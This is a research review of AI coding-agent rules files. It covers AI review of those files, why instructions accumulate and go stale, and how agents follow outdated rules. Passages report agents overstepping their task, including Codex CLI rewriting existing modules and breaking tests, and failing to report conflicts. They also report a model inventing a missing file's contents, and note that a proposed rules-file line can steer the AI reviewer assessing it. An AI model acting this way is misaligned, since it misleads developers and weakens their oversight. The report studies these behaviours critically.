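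OpenCode recovered 75 concerns (3.9%), Claude Code 62 (3.2%) and Codex 25 (1.3%). Together they recovered 132 (6.9%), and in 347 of the pull requests none of them recovered any. Codex scored low partly because it wrote so little. About a third of its reviews were shorter than 600 characters.

Yang and colleagues attribute the low scores to AI reviewers being able to verify facts but unable to judge whether a rule is worth having. Some of the results fit this explanation. None of the agents recovered any of the 38 concerns about fabricated content, and only one of 146 concerns about triviality turned up in any review. But OpenCode and Claude Code did better than their averages on overreach, which is almost purely a matter of judgment, each recovering 5 of 98 concerns. Formatting needs the least judgment, so it should have been the easiest category if judgment were the main obstacle, yet OpenCode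 recovered 2 of 76 concerns and the other two agents recovered none.

A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that two reviewers rarely choose to mention the same thing. A third of the benchmark's concerns are about something missing, and a short rules file could be missing almost anything. The benchmark has no baseline from a second person reviewing the same changes, so a score of 3.9% is hard to interpret.

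Some of the AI reviews were wrong. OpenCode listed the folder structure as one of a rules file's strengths, though the file referred to a directory that didn't exist. Yang and colleagues also say that Codex and Claude Code invented a fact when both wrote that Java 25 was the latest version with long-term support, contradicting a person who had approved Java 21. This example is weaker, because Java 25 did come out as a long-term-support version in September 2025. If the agents made a mistake, it was to judge an older change by what was true when they ran.

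The test also used models that have since been replaced by newer ones, and it ran each agent only once. Until version 2.1.223 of Claude Code, the `/review` command made a single pass over a pull request. The benchmark doesn't cover the newer service described in Anthropic's *Code Review*, in which several agents look for different kinds of problem and a further step checks their findings.

### Is recall a fair measure?

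Recall is the share of a known list of concerns that a reviewer finds. An AI reviewer gets no credit for a valid point that is not on the list, and studies of ordinary code suggest there are many such points. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) turned people's review comments into tests and credited an AI reviewer if a coding agent that followed its advice could pass them. Claude Code passed 32.1% and Codex 20.1%. Yet two people who read 92 of the AI comments judged 77 of them (84%) useful.

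Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) found the same pattern with an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*. The model matched 10% of people's comments, and about 40% of its additional comments made a meaningful point. The lists are also incomplete. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found in *CodeReviewBench* that each new pass over the same 50 pull requests turned up real problems that the previous one had missed.

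Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and claim only that the agents fail to recover human judgment, not that they add nothing. But they also conclude that the agents review code competently and fail specifically on rules files, citing the 20–32% from the test-based code benchmark. The two benchmarks are too different to support that conclusion. The code benchmark started with 1,313 comments and kept the 234 that could become a test and that a coding agent could fix. This removed many of the vague or debatable points that remain in the rules-file benchmark.

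The GPT-4 Turbo result is a somewhat closer comparison. Its share rises from 10% to 23% if partial matches count. These include matches that found the right problem but proposed a different fix, which the rules-file judges also accepted. That is still well above 3.9%, but the model had an easier task because it saw only files that a person had commented on. Rules files are probably harder for AI reviewers than code, but nobody has measured by how much.

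Low recall does matter to a team deciding whether to rely on an AI reviewer. Where the outcome was known, the developers who opened the pull requests acted on 71% of the concerns that all three agents missed. That figure is partly a result of the method, because the coders treated acting on a concern as one sign that it was valid. Still, the project's own developers thought most of these concerns worth fixing, and a team that had replaced its human reviewers with one of these agents would have lost nearly all of them. The benchmark doesn't measure how often the agents' other comments were right, so it's unknown whether the team would have gained as many valid points in return.

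### When the reviewer loads the text under review

An AI reviewer has a further problem, because the rules file may be part of its own instructions. GitHub (2026) announced in July that Copilot's code reviewer now takes its instructions, including AGENTS.md, from the branch with the proposed changes instead of the version the project has already accepted. The change is meant to let developers try out new instructions before merging them, but it also means that a proposed line can influence the reviewer that is supposed to assess it.

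This can happen without an attacker. Suppose an agent adds "Don't comment on documentation" to AGENTS.md because a developer was tired of remarks about spelling. The reviewer may apply the rule to AGENTS.md itself and skip everything else in the change. Yang and colleagues report that their agents sometimes obeyed the rules they were meant to audit, but don't say how often.

Anthropic's service reads CLAUDE.md as background and by default reports new violations of it as minor issues. It also flags lines in CLAUDE.md that a code change has made outdated, which is one of the few automatic checks for stale instructions. It never approves or blocks a pull request, so someone still has to act on what it finds. Teams can use a file called REVIEW.md to tell it what to ignore, and Anthropic lists machine-written branches among the common things to skip. If a team skipped those branches, the service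 would report nothing about a rules file that an agent had edited on one of them.

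## Why do instructions pile up and seldom get deleted?

People seldom delete a bad line once it has passed review. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracks individual instructions through the histories of CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and Copilot instruction files in 1,867 public GitHub repositories. The files tended to grow until somebody deleted most of the text at once.

### How the files grow

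Chakrabarti's program split each version of a file into single instructions, leaving out headings, code and tables. It then matched them to the instructions in the next version, allowing for small changes in wording. On a hand-labelled sample of 50 version changes, every match it made was correct, and it found 93.3% of the true matches. This produced 247,694 instruction lifetimes. The table's first row is what remains after subtracting the others.

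| What happened to the instruction | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It was still in the file when the recorded history ended | 122,424 | 49.4% |
| It disappeared in a wholesale rewrite | 84,233 | 34.0% |
| Someone deleted it in a smaller edit | 40,355 | 16.3% |
| It moved to a neighbouring file | 682 | 0.3% |

Wholesale rewrites, meaning commits that remove at least three quarters of a file's instructions, caused 67.2% of all disappearances. The median rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12, and about three in ten left the file empty. Only 3.3% of rewrites carried any text over to another file, so moves from CLAUDE.md to AGENTS.md probably account for few of them. Committers mentioned in about 5% of the commit messages that the file had grown too long, and in none that it had stopped working.

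Over a file's life, the number of instructions rose by 226% on average, and each commit that wasn't a rewrite added a net 4.7. A minority of files grew far more than the rest, which raised the average growth. The median file with more than one version grew by only about 19%, and 26.6% of the repositories with such files ended up with fewer instructions than they started with. The median file ended with 39 instructions, and a tenth of files had 131 or more.

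After a rewrite, files add instructions more slowly than before, though their percentage growth is faster because they are much smaller. Chakrabarti also reports growth of 4.8% per commit after a rewrite, compared with 2.8% before, in 52 files with at least ten commits on each side of their first rewrite. If the median size just before the rewrite is set at 100, the files grew from 79 to 100 over the previous ten commits, fell to 27, and then reached 39 over the next ten. A rewrite therefore keeps files smaller for some time.

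Other studies also find more additions than deletions. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) labelled 100 commits to existing files. Of these, 66 added instructions and at most 19 removed any. Chakrabarti's study took its list of repositories from this one, so the two are not independent. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software*, Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues (2026) examined the ten most-edited AGENTS.md files in another sample and found 78 commits that added instruction lines and 23 that removed them. In the pull requests from coding agents that Shanto and colleagues studied, headings about tools and agent configuration appeared 383 times and disappeared 149 times.

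Rules about performance and security are an exception. They rarely change, but more than 60% of the changes to them are deletions, according to *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026). In the same study's survey, 77.8% of developers said they changed their rules partly to correct the AI's errors, usually by adding a prohibition.

### Why deleting is harder than adding

A developer whose agent has just made a mistake knows what went wrong and can add a line about it in seconds. Deleting the line a year later is harder. Suppose a file contains "Run the tests one at a time" and nobody remembers why. Perhaps two tests once shared a database, and someone may have since separated them. If the developer deletes the line and the problem still exists, tests may start failing at random weeks later, and nobody may connect the failures with the deletion. Keeping the line makes every session a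 little slower, but it looks safer each time someone considers deleting it.

Chakrabarti argues that instructions pile up because people forget the reasons for them while they are still in the file. Rereading the file seldom helps, because most directives in Zarzycki's census had no stated reason. Chakrabarti searched for phrases such as "because" or "so that" and found them in only 0.9% of instructions, but a keyword search misses reasons that are worded differently. If an agent wrote the instruction, there may be nobody to ask, because the session in which the agent wrote it is over.

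A maintainer who doesn't remember why a line was added could in principle remove it and see whether the agent's work gets worse. But two lines may prevent the same problem, so that it returns only when both are removed. Chakrabarti points out that a maintainer would have to test every combination of lines to be certain of finding the smallest adequate file. For the median file, that is $2^{39}$ combinations, or about 550 billion.

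This overstates the practical difficulty. A maintainer who removes one line at a time, testing after each removal and continuing from the shorter file, needs only 39 rounds and will keep one of two overlapping lines. The final file will be shorter, though it may not be the shortest possible. Choosing the tests is harder, because they have to include the situation that led someone to write the line, which nobody remembers.

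When the reason for a rule is on record, testing whether the rule is still needed can be cheap. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, logged 118 agent failures over about six weeks in a personal repository and later replayed five of them, three times each with and without the fix that had followed. The 30 sessions took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished four of the five tasks, and in three of those the old failure did not recur even without the fix. Only one of the three involved removing a written rule, which told the agent to check the newest log entry first, and three runs are too few to prove that a failure is gone. Still, the result suggests that a rule may also become unnecessary because a newer model no longer makes the mistake, and nothing in the file will show this.

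The same repository's rule text grew 3.5-fold in 18 days. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then cut it by 32% by hand, and it grew back by 27% in three weeks. A size limit on AGENTS.md shrank that file, but rules moved into other files that the agent loads on demand. Some of this growth was deliberate, because the repository's policy was to turn every mistake that might recur into a written rule or an automatic check.

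### A model of the growth

Chakrabarti turns the explanation into a model. Let $a$ be an instruction's age, counted in commits to its file. Someone deletes the instruction at that age only if they still know why it is there and can see that it is no longer needed. If the chance of knowing the reason falls by the same proportion with every commit, and the chance $s$ that the instruction is unnecessary stays the same, the chance of deletion is

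$$h(a) \approx s\,e^{-ba},$$

where $b$ sets how quickly the reason is lost. The share of instructions that nobody ever deletes is the product of the chances of surviving each commit:

$$S = \prod_{a \ge 1} \bigl(1 - h(a)\bigr).$$

If the chance of deletion stayed constant, $S$ would be zero. Every instruction would go eventually, and the file would level off at the size where deletions match additions. But because $h(a)$ shrinks geometrically, its sum over all ages is finite and $S$ is greater than zero. With $A$ additions per commit, the expected size after $t$ commits is

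$$\mathbb{E}|D_t| = A \times S \times t + \text{constant}.$$

The file therefore grows at a steady rate as long as people add to it, even if the project's needs stay the same.

Chakrabarti estimates $s$ at 0.072 and $b$ at 0.222, so the chance of deletion halves every $\ln 2 / 0.222 = 3.1$ commits. A new instruction has about a 5.8% chance of deletion at the next commit, 3% at the fourth and under 1% at the tenth. Multiplying the chances of surviving each commit gives $S$ = 74.5%, the chance that the instruction is never deleted.

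To produce the net growth of 4.7 instructions per commit, $A$ must be about $4.7 / 0.745 = 6.3$. Over ten commits, people would add about 63 instructions and eventually delete 16 of them. The 6.3 is calculated from the model, not measured. As a rough check, Chakrabarti elsewhere counts 125,941 additions, which would be 6.5 per commit over the 19,267 commits used to calculate net growth, though the two counts may not cover the same commits.

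The model behind the 74.5% leaves out wholesale rewrites, which removed twice as many instructions as ordinary deletions did, so the figure describes only the stretches between rewrites. It also relies on extending a curve far beyond the histories of most files, and it depends on how quickly the chance of deletion falls. Chakrabarti gets the half-life of 3.1 commits by fitting a curve to each repository and combining the results. In a simpler estimate over ages of up to 50 commits, the chance falls by only about 4% per commit, which would be a half-life of about 16 commits.

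### Do other explanations fit?

Chakrabarti compared lost reasons with four other explanations.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What Chakrabarti found |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions go out of date as the project changes | People delete older instructions more often | They delete older instructions less often |
| The file turns to new concerns | People delete older instructions more often, whoever wrote them | They delete older instructions less often, and authors delete their own 1.33 times as often as other people do |
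| Weak instructions go early and sturdy ones remain | The chance of deletion falls, but along a differently shaped curve | The geometric curve fits better |
| Maintainers do a fixed amount of pruning, however long the file is | Deletions per commit stay flat as the file grows | Deletions increase, though more slowly than the file, and the fall with age remains after adjusting for length |

Instructions do go out of date, but the results in the first row show that this doesn't lead people to delete older ones more often. The evidence is weaker against the explanation that people prune a fixed amount, and Chakrabarti accepts that this may contribute to the growth.

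The hardest explanation to rule out is that sturdy instructions are the ones that remain. The histories show only how often people delete instructions of a given age. That rate could fall with age because people forget the reasons for the instructions, or because they delete the mistakes early and the rest are worth keeping. With Chakrabarti's preferred method, the geometric curve explains 82% of the variation, while the curve for sturdy instructions fits worse than a flat average. With a second method in the same paper, the gap is much smaller, at 66% and 54%. In a further test, differences in sturdiness explained just 4.8% of the fall with age, but that test compared whole files, not the instructions within a file.

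The best evidence for forgetting is that people delete their own instructions more readily than other people's. Even within the same commit and the same section of a file, they deleted their own 1.16 times as often. Better memory of their own instructions would explain this, but so would reluctance to delete a colleague's work.

### Does recording the reason help?

Chakrabarti therefore ran an experiment in which some maintainers had the reasons and others didn't. The tasks came from IFEval, a benchmark of writing requests with requirements that a program can check, such as using no commas or writing exactly four paragraphs. Chakrabarti hid the requirements, and in each round Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a response given the current list of instructions. The program checked two of the hidden requirements, and then the maintainer, another copy of the model, added or deleted instructions. It had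 no memory of earlier rounds and saw only vague complaints, for example that the response had the wrong number of sentences.

In one condition, the maintainer attached a comment to every instruction. The comment recorded the failure that prompted the instruction, a guess at the hidden requirement, what would prove the guess wrong, and which guesses earlier maintainers had ruled out. Later maintainers read the comments, but the software removed them before the writing model received the list. The excess size in the table is how much longer the list was than IFEval's own list, which averages 2.2 instructions. The run had 184 tasks and 51 rounds.

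| Comments the maintainer read | Instructions at the end | Excess size | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | +211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic comments unrelated to the task | 5.3 | +147.9% | 42.6% |
| The recorded reasons | 2.2 | +1.4% | 44.0% |

Adding comments with reasons stopped the lists of instructions from growing but didn't improve the responses. Responses meet 85.6% of the requirements when the model is given IFEval's own instructions, so the commented lists often had the wrong content even though they were the right length.

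A shorter run, with 64 tasks and 15 rounds, used a stricter control in which the maintainer read detailed comments from other tasks. These irrelevant comments shrank the lists at least as much as real ones did. Measured against a slightly shorter reference list, excess size was −0.2% with irrelevant comments, +12.7% with real ones and +56.0% with none. But the share of requirements the responses met was 5.1 percentage points lower with irrelevant comments than with real ones. Detailed comments of any kind may therefore prompt a maintainer to delete more, while relevant ones may help it keep what the task needs.

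The form of the comment also mattered. When maintainers wrote free-form notes instead of filling in the fixed fields, 99.4% of the reduction in size disappeared. The experiment supports keeping a structured record of failures and failed guesses, but it doesn't show that adding a "because" clause to each line would help. Chakrabarti chose this form after trying five others on the same kind of task, so it may suit these tasks better than other kinds.

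More capable maintainers accumulated more instructions. Without comments, Claude Opus 5 ended with lists 6.7 times as long as IFEval's, compared with 1.7 times for Haiku 4.5. Comments helped Opus most, but its lists were still more than three times as long as IFEval's. On a set of coding conventions, which are closer to what a real rules file contains, lists without comments ended only 1.7% longer than the reference after six rounds, and lists with comments ended 32.7% shorter.

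Unlike a real project, each of these tasks has a fixed set of requirements and gives feedback in every round. A rule in a real file may apply to one session in fifty. Chakrabarti added a small test on 11 real files, each as it stood just before a complete rewrite. One model read the project's history up to that point and wrote the missing comments. Another pruned the file twice, once with the comments and once without. An agent then attempted 37 tasks from the project's later history under each version, and two judge models assessed how well it followed the instructions that the real maintainers had kept.

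| Version of the file | Instructions per file | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the maintainers' own rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| After a model pruned it without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| After a model pruned it with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

Chakrabarti's headline 17.7% improvement is the difference between the two versions that a model pruned. Pruning with comments gained 2.1 percentage points over leaving the file alone. Removing 6% of the instructions without comments did as much harm as the maintainers' removal of 75%, which suggests the results are quite noisy. Because each model pruned the file only once, the test can't show whether comments would stop a real file from growing again.

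In Claude Code, such reasons could go in the HTML comments that the software already removes from CLAUDE.md. Chakrabarti advises keeping a person involved in deletions and exempting safety instructions.

### Files that nobody edits

The growth study describes files that people edit, but many rules files never change after their first commit. Estimates of how many vary widely.

In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 441 private repositories from 27 companies and found that 73.8% of the AI configuration files had never changed, the highest share in the table. Fewer than half of those repositories contained any such files, and the analysis of changes over time covered 196 repositories. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) counted the commits to 6,145 configuration files. The other rows come from studies of public projects on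 GitHub.

| Study | What it counted | Never edited after creation |
|---|---|---|
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | AI configuration files of all kinds in companies | 73.8% |
| *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* | AI configuration files | 58.5% |
| Mohsenimofidi and colleagues | 155 early AGENTS.md files | 50% |
| *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* | Rules files in established projects | 38% |
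| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | Rules files in projects that use agents | 33–41%, depending on the format |
| Zarzycki | AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md together, in popular projects | 18.2% |

Several differences between the studies can explain why 73.8% of files are untouched in one and 81.8% of instruction sets are edited in the other. The company study also counted tool settings, saved commands and definitions of specialised agents, which may need fewer changes than a main rules file. Zarzycki counted a project's instructions as edited if either of its two files had changed. Counted separately, 20.0% of AGENTS.md files and 32.3% of CLAUDE.md files had never changed. Zarzycki's projects were also all popular and active, and people working on a busy project have more chances to notice an agent's mistakes and write rules about them.

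Age also partly explains why the files have changed so little. Two thirds of those in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* were less than six months old, and some will have changed since. But age doesn't explain all of it, because among files created since the start of 2024, the median AI configuration file had 0.4 commits a month, compared with 0.75 for the files that set up a project's automated builds and tests.

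Old lines usually stay in a rules file, whether the project neglects the file or keeps adding to it.

### How much of the text is out of date?

An old line does no harm if it is still correct. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) looked for outdated lines using an existing checker for outdated documentation, which extracts the names of functions, files and other code elements from a rules file. A name counts as stale if it was in the code when the project created the rules file but no longer is. The checker found at least one stale name in 82 of 356 repositories (23.0%). However, only 230 of the 18,048 names it could trace were stale (1.27%), and the median affected repository had just one.

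The 23.0% could be too high or too low. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the names flagged as stale and found that 32 were stale, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear. The checker also doesn't check names added to the file after its creation, which is a serious gap for files that change mainly by addition.

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, from November 2026, covers far more projects and tracks claims over time. It checked 41,090 statements about file and folder locations in 3,346 open-source projects. A program couldn't find 5.3% of the paths, but many of those were examples or referred to something outside the project. After people inspected a sample, the estimated share of real errors fell to 2.2%. The corresponding figure for READMEs was 3.5%, so rules files describe a project's layout about as accurately as the documentation meant for people.

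Slightly more than half of the real errors had been wrong from the start, for instance because the file described a folder that nobody ever created. Of the paths that were right at first, about 1 in 100 went wrong each month. Half of these went wrong within 20 days of being written, perhaps because the project was still reorganising its code. People or agents corrected or removed 61% of the outdated paths, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The remaining 39% had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study's data ended, which suggests that an outdated path tends to stay in the file if it isn't fixed right away.

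*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) studied 367 files and did not find more errors in those that had gone unedited through more changes to the code, which suggests that errors don't build up steadily through neglect. Outdated instructions also occur in busy projects. Xu and Wu describe how the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building interfaces, but an instruction file for agents still referred to version 18 for another 13 days. In the repository of Codex CLI itself, an AGENTS.md file contained, for 24 days, an instruction to update a document that no longer existed.

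Paths and names are the easiest statements to check, and an agent that looks for a missing folder gets an error. These studies do not count outdated conventions, such as the line about `print`, which an agent can follow without getting an error.

The November study did test one kind of rule, which restricts the parts of a project or the outside libraries that code may use. Of 184 such rules, the code already broke 33 (18%) on the day someone wrote them. In 26 of those cases, all of the offending code was older than the project's first rules file. Some of these rules describe a goal. One forbids the MUI library because the team is "actively removing it". The code used MUI in 132 places when the team wrote the rule and in 74 when the study's data ended, so the rule was working. Another project forbids a standard Go library in its business code, but that code used the library in 107 places at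 both dates. Most of the broken rules include no note that the code doesn't comply yet. A maintainer who finds one can't tell from the mismatch alone whether it is a leftover to delete or a goal the team is still working towards.

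## How do old instructions change later sessions, and does the developer notice?

When the rules file and the existing code disagree, a maintainer can put off the decision, but an agent writing new code has to follow one or the other. Xu and Wu tested which one agents follow. They built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight working modules, passing tests, a rules file and a request for a new feature. The existing code used one set of conventions throughout, and the rules file required another. To add the feature, an agent had to choose between them four or five times, for example on how to store amounts of money or signal errors.

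The choices covered 16 kinds of convention, and each kind appeared in both directions. For example, some projects had a rules file that required `print` and code that used logging, and others had the reverse. A model that preferred logging would therefore match the file in some projects and the code in others, so its preference would not bias the total toward either.

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, attempted every project four times. In two of the four attempts, the developer's personal rules file also contained a one-sentence instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" wherever code and documentation disagreed, and to list each disagreement in the final reply. The agents worked unattended on fresh copies of the projects, and Claude Code's auto memory was off. There were 320 runs in total, 80 for each column of the table.

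| | Claude Code, no sentence | Claude Code, with the sentence | Codex CLI, no sentence | Codex CLI, with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs whose final reply named a conflict | 79 | 80 | 2 | 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 | 80 | 63 | 80 |

Without the sentence, the agents followed the outdated rules file in 90.1% of choices (86.4% for Claude Code and 93.9% for Codex CLI). They followed the code in 4.2%, and the rest matched neither. With the sentence, they followed the code in 91.4% of choices.

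### What the developer sees

In one task, the rules file required `print` for messages, but the existing modules used logging. Claude Code wrote the new feature with `print` and mentioned in its final reply that the existing code used logging. A `print` call only writes to the terminal, whereas logging can record each message's time and severity and save it to a file. A team that watches its log files would get no messages from the new feature. With the extra sentence, Claude Code wrote the feature with logging and listed the conflicts it had found.

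A developer who read the first reply carefully would have learned that the file and the code conflicted, but not which was out of date. Another of Claude Code's replies listed four modules whose logging, file paths and imports "go against CLAUDE.md", which makes the working code sound like the mistake. A busy developer might then change the modules and leave the outdated lines in CLAUDE.md.

Codex CLI gave developers much less information. In 60 of its 80 runs without the sentence, it followed the file and mentioned no conflict. In the other 20, spread over 12 projects, it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. In a project called kanbanlite, for instance, AGENTS.md required plain text constants instead of an enumeration (a fixed list of named values). Codex CLI replaced the enumeration `Column` in an existing module, so the original tests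 could no longer import it.

After each run, Xu and Wu restored the project's original tests and ran them. The tests failed in 17 of the 20 rewrites. An agent that rewrites code can also edit the tests to match, and a developer who runs the edited tests may see no failure. Xu and Wu don't report how often Codex CLI edited the tests, so it's unclear how many of the 17 failures a developer would have noticed.

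In the runs without a rewrite, the tests gave no warning. They passed in all 80 of Claude Code's runs without the sentence, although most of the new code in those runs used the wrong conventions. The developer's only notice was the final reply, which nobody may read in a scheduled run.

### Why does one sentence work?

Xu and Wu attribute the results to the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the rules file above the code. They predicted from this that agents would follow an outdated file even after noticing the conflict, and that a sentence delivered with the file would make them follow the code instead. Both predictions held. The added sentence ranks equally with the rules file and addresses this situation directly, so an agent that follows the code is also following an instruction.

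However, a simpler explanation makes the same predictions. The agent may assume that the rules file describes what the team wants and that the code hasn't caught up yet. It would then notice the conflict, follow the file anyway, and change course when told that the code takes precedence. It would also have a reason to rewrite the old modules, as Codex CLI did. This assumption is sometimes correct, because some rules describe goals the code doesn't meet yet.

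The main risk of adopting the sentence is that an agent may follow outdated code when the rules file is right. The experiment didn't test this, because the rules file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. In the project that was phasing out the MUI library, an agent with the sentence might take the remaining uses as the convention and add more. It would still tell the developer, because the sentence also requires it to report conflicts. During a migration, a team could limit the sentence to conventions that aren't changing, but nobody has tested that version.

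The 90.1% figure measures how often an agent follows an outdated line once its task depends on that line, not how often ordinary sessions go wrong. Xu and Wu built conflicts into the choices that each feature required, whereas Treude and Baltes found few stale names in real rules files. Xu and Wu also ran each product with only one model, and real projects are larger and less consistent than the ones they tested.

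### Is an outdated file worse than none?

Xu and Wu did not test the agent without a rules file. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, did so in the earlier study that this experiment builds on. They gave agents a written engineering standard that contradicted working code in the same project. For example, the standard required whole cents for money, while the code used floating-point division, which can introduce rounding errors. The agents followed the standard on every contested choice in all 39 trials.

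The models might simply have been following good practice, so the researchers swapped the two sources. The agents then followed the standard even though it made their code worse, dividing money into floating-point numbers and recording times without a time zone. A further comparison, with ten trials per condition, measured the harm from a wrong standard.

| What the agent had | Choices that took the better form |
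|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the code | 100% |
| Only the code, which used the better form | 33% |
| A standard that required the worse form | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated conventions file is better than keeping it. That follows for a file like theirs, which was wrong on every contested point. But most real files have a few wrong lines among many correct ones, and deleting the file would remove both. The gap between 33% and 100% suggests how much a correct line can help.

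Agents with no written rule copied the code's convention in only 33% of choices, but agents given Xu and Wu's added sentence did so in 91.4%. The sentence therefore probably both cancels the outdated lines and makes agents take their conventions from the code, which they often don't do otherwise. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from studies that used different tasks and models.

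The two studies also differ on whether agents follow instructions about money. In Xu and Wu's experiment, money and configuration were the only two kinds of convention for which Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices. The files required each convention in about half of the relevant projects, so a model that always handled money in its own preferred way would produce roughly this result. Sonnet 5.5 may not follow an outdated instruction when it has a strong default for what is correct. The agents in the earlier study showed no sign of this.

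Mohammadi and colleagues also tested what happens when information that the agent needs is missing, as it would be if a rules file referred to a deleted document. The tasks depended on random values found only in certain files, and the researchers withheld those files. Claude Opus reported that it was blocked in all eight trials, Claude Fable in six, Claude Sonnet in two and Claude Haiku in one. GPT-5 in Codex CLI and GLM-5.2 in OpenCode never did, and produced confident but wrong code each time. In three trials, Haiku created the missing file and made up its contents. The exact rates are unreliable with so few trials, but the models differed widely, so whether a developer learns of a dead reference may depend on the model.

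### Do rules files improve the agent's work?

An outdated file clearly does harm, but it is less clear how much an accurate one helps. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich, tested this with four pairings of agent and model. The agents attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard collection of real bug reports, and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had added rules files. An attempt succeeded if the code passed the tests.

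Compared with having no file, files that the agents generated with their own set-up commands lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and by 2% on the other tasks. The developers' own files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The cost rose by 20% and 23% with generated files and by up to 19% with the developers' files.

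The agents acted on the files. They used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests, and searched and read more of the project, which explains much of the extra cost. Most of the files contained an overview of the project, but these overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps. GPT-5.1 Mini used some of its steps to find and reread the rules file, although the text was already in its context.

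Passing tests is also only part of what a rules file is for. A model wrote new tests for many of the 138 tasks, with instructions that they should accept any working solution, so an agent would get no credit for following the project's conventions. Another model rewrote the task descriptions to include precise specifications, which may have supplied some of what a developer would otherwise put in the rules file.

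Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*, found savings instead. They had Codex redo 124 small pull requests from ten projects, with and without AGENTS.md. With the file, the median running time fell by 28.64%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median number of tokens (word fragments) the model wrote fell by 16.58%.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. The ETH Zurich group measured steps and cost, while Lulla and colleagues found savings in time and output tokens. Total tokens in the second study, which were mostly input, rose by 1.3% at the median. Lulla and colleagues didn't test whether the code was correct, and only checked in a sample of 50 tasks that the agent had made a real attempt. An agent can finish sooner because it finds its way around the code faster or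 because it runs fewer tests, and their data can't separate the two.

The two studies still partly conflict. In the ETH Zurich experiment, GPT-5.2 produced 20% more reasoning text with the developers' files, whereas a coding version of the same model wrote less in the study by Lulla and colleagues. The choice of tasks may explain the difference. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of at most 100 lines, in projects whose AGENTS.md covered the architecture and conventions. A good description of these may save the most searching when the change is small.

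*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) notes that the efficiency study did not control how the file's text reached the model, which is another possible cause. The paper's own experiment removed AGENTS.md from the project folder in every condition and supplied the text separately, so an agent could not reopen the file as GPT-5.1 Mini had.

### Does the agent keep following the file?

Success rates are a poor measure of whether an agent obeys a particular line in its rules file. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) measured obedience with an instruction that has no effect on how the code runs. The rules file told Claude Code to start every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. Without the instruction, no model wrote the comment in any of 1,669 functions. McMillan varied the rules file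 around this line across 1,650 sessions on two TypeScript projects. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the main project.

| What varied | Versions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position in a file of 250 lines | Line 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with two more in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
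| A contradicting instruction in AGENTS.md | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For length and contradiction, the data favour no effect. For position and number of files, an effect of up to about six percentage points remains possible. The results neither support nor refute Anthropic's advice to keep CLAUDE.md under 200 lines. McMillan measured one instruction surrounded by filler, which doesn't show whether an agent follows a hundred rules as reliably as ten.

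A team that corrects a rule in one file but leaves the old line in another may see no change. The AGENTS.md file contradicted the original instruction by prohibiting comments of this kind inside functions, but the agent wrote them just as often. This may be because the original instruction was more specific and came with a reason. Xu and Wu's sentence did change what agents wrote, but it stated which source takes precedence.

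Compliance depended much more on the task. It ranged from 84.4% when the agent wrote a new button to 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. It also fell as the session went on. On average, each further function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6%. An agent that starts at 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1, would have odds of

$$4 \times 0.944^{10} \approx 2.25$$

after ten more functions, or a compliance rate of 69%.

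The results behind that average varied widely by task. The odds fell by about 17% per function when the agent built an analytics dashboard, by 4.5% in the sidebar task, and not measurably when it added a login system. In many cases the rate dropped within the first few functions instead of declining steadily. McMillan noticed the effect only while analysing the data and says it needs independent replication.

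Mohammadi and colleagues found no such decline. They gave an agent 16 rules once, then up to 96 unrelated tasks. In seven trials it followed every rule over roughly 140,000 tokens. A long context alone doesn't seem to make agents stop following instructions. The results may differ because McMillan's agents wrote about 15 functions in response to a single request, while each of Mohammadi's tasks began with a new prompt.

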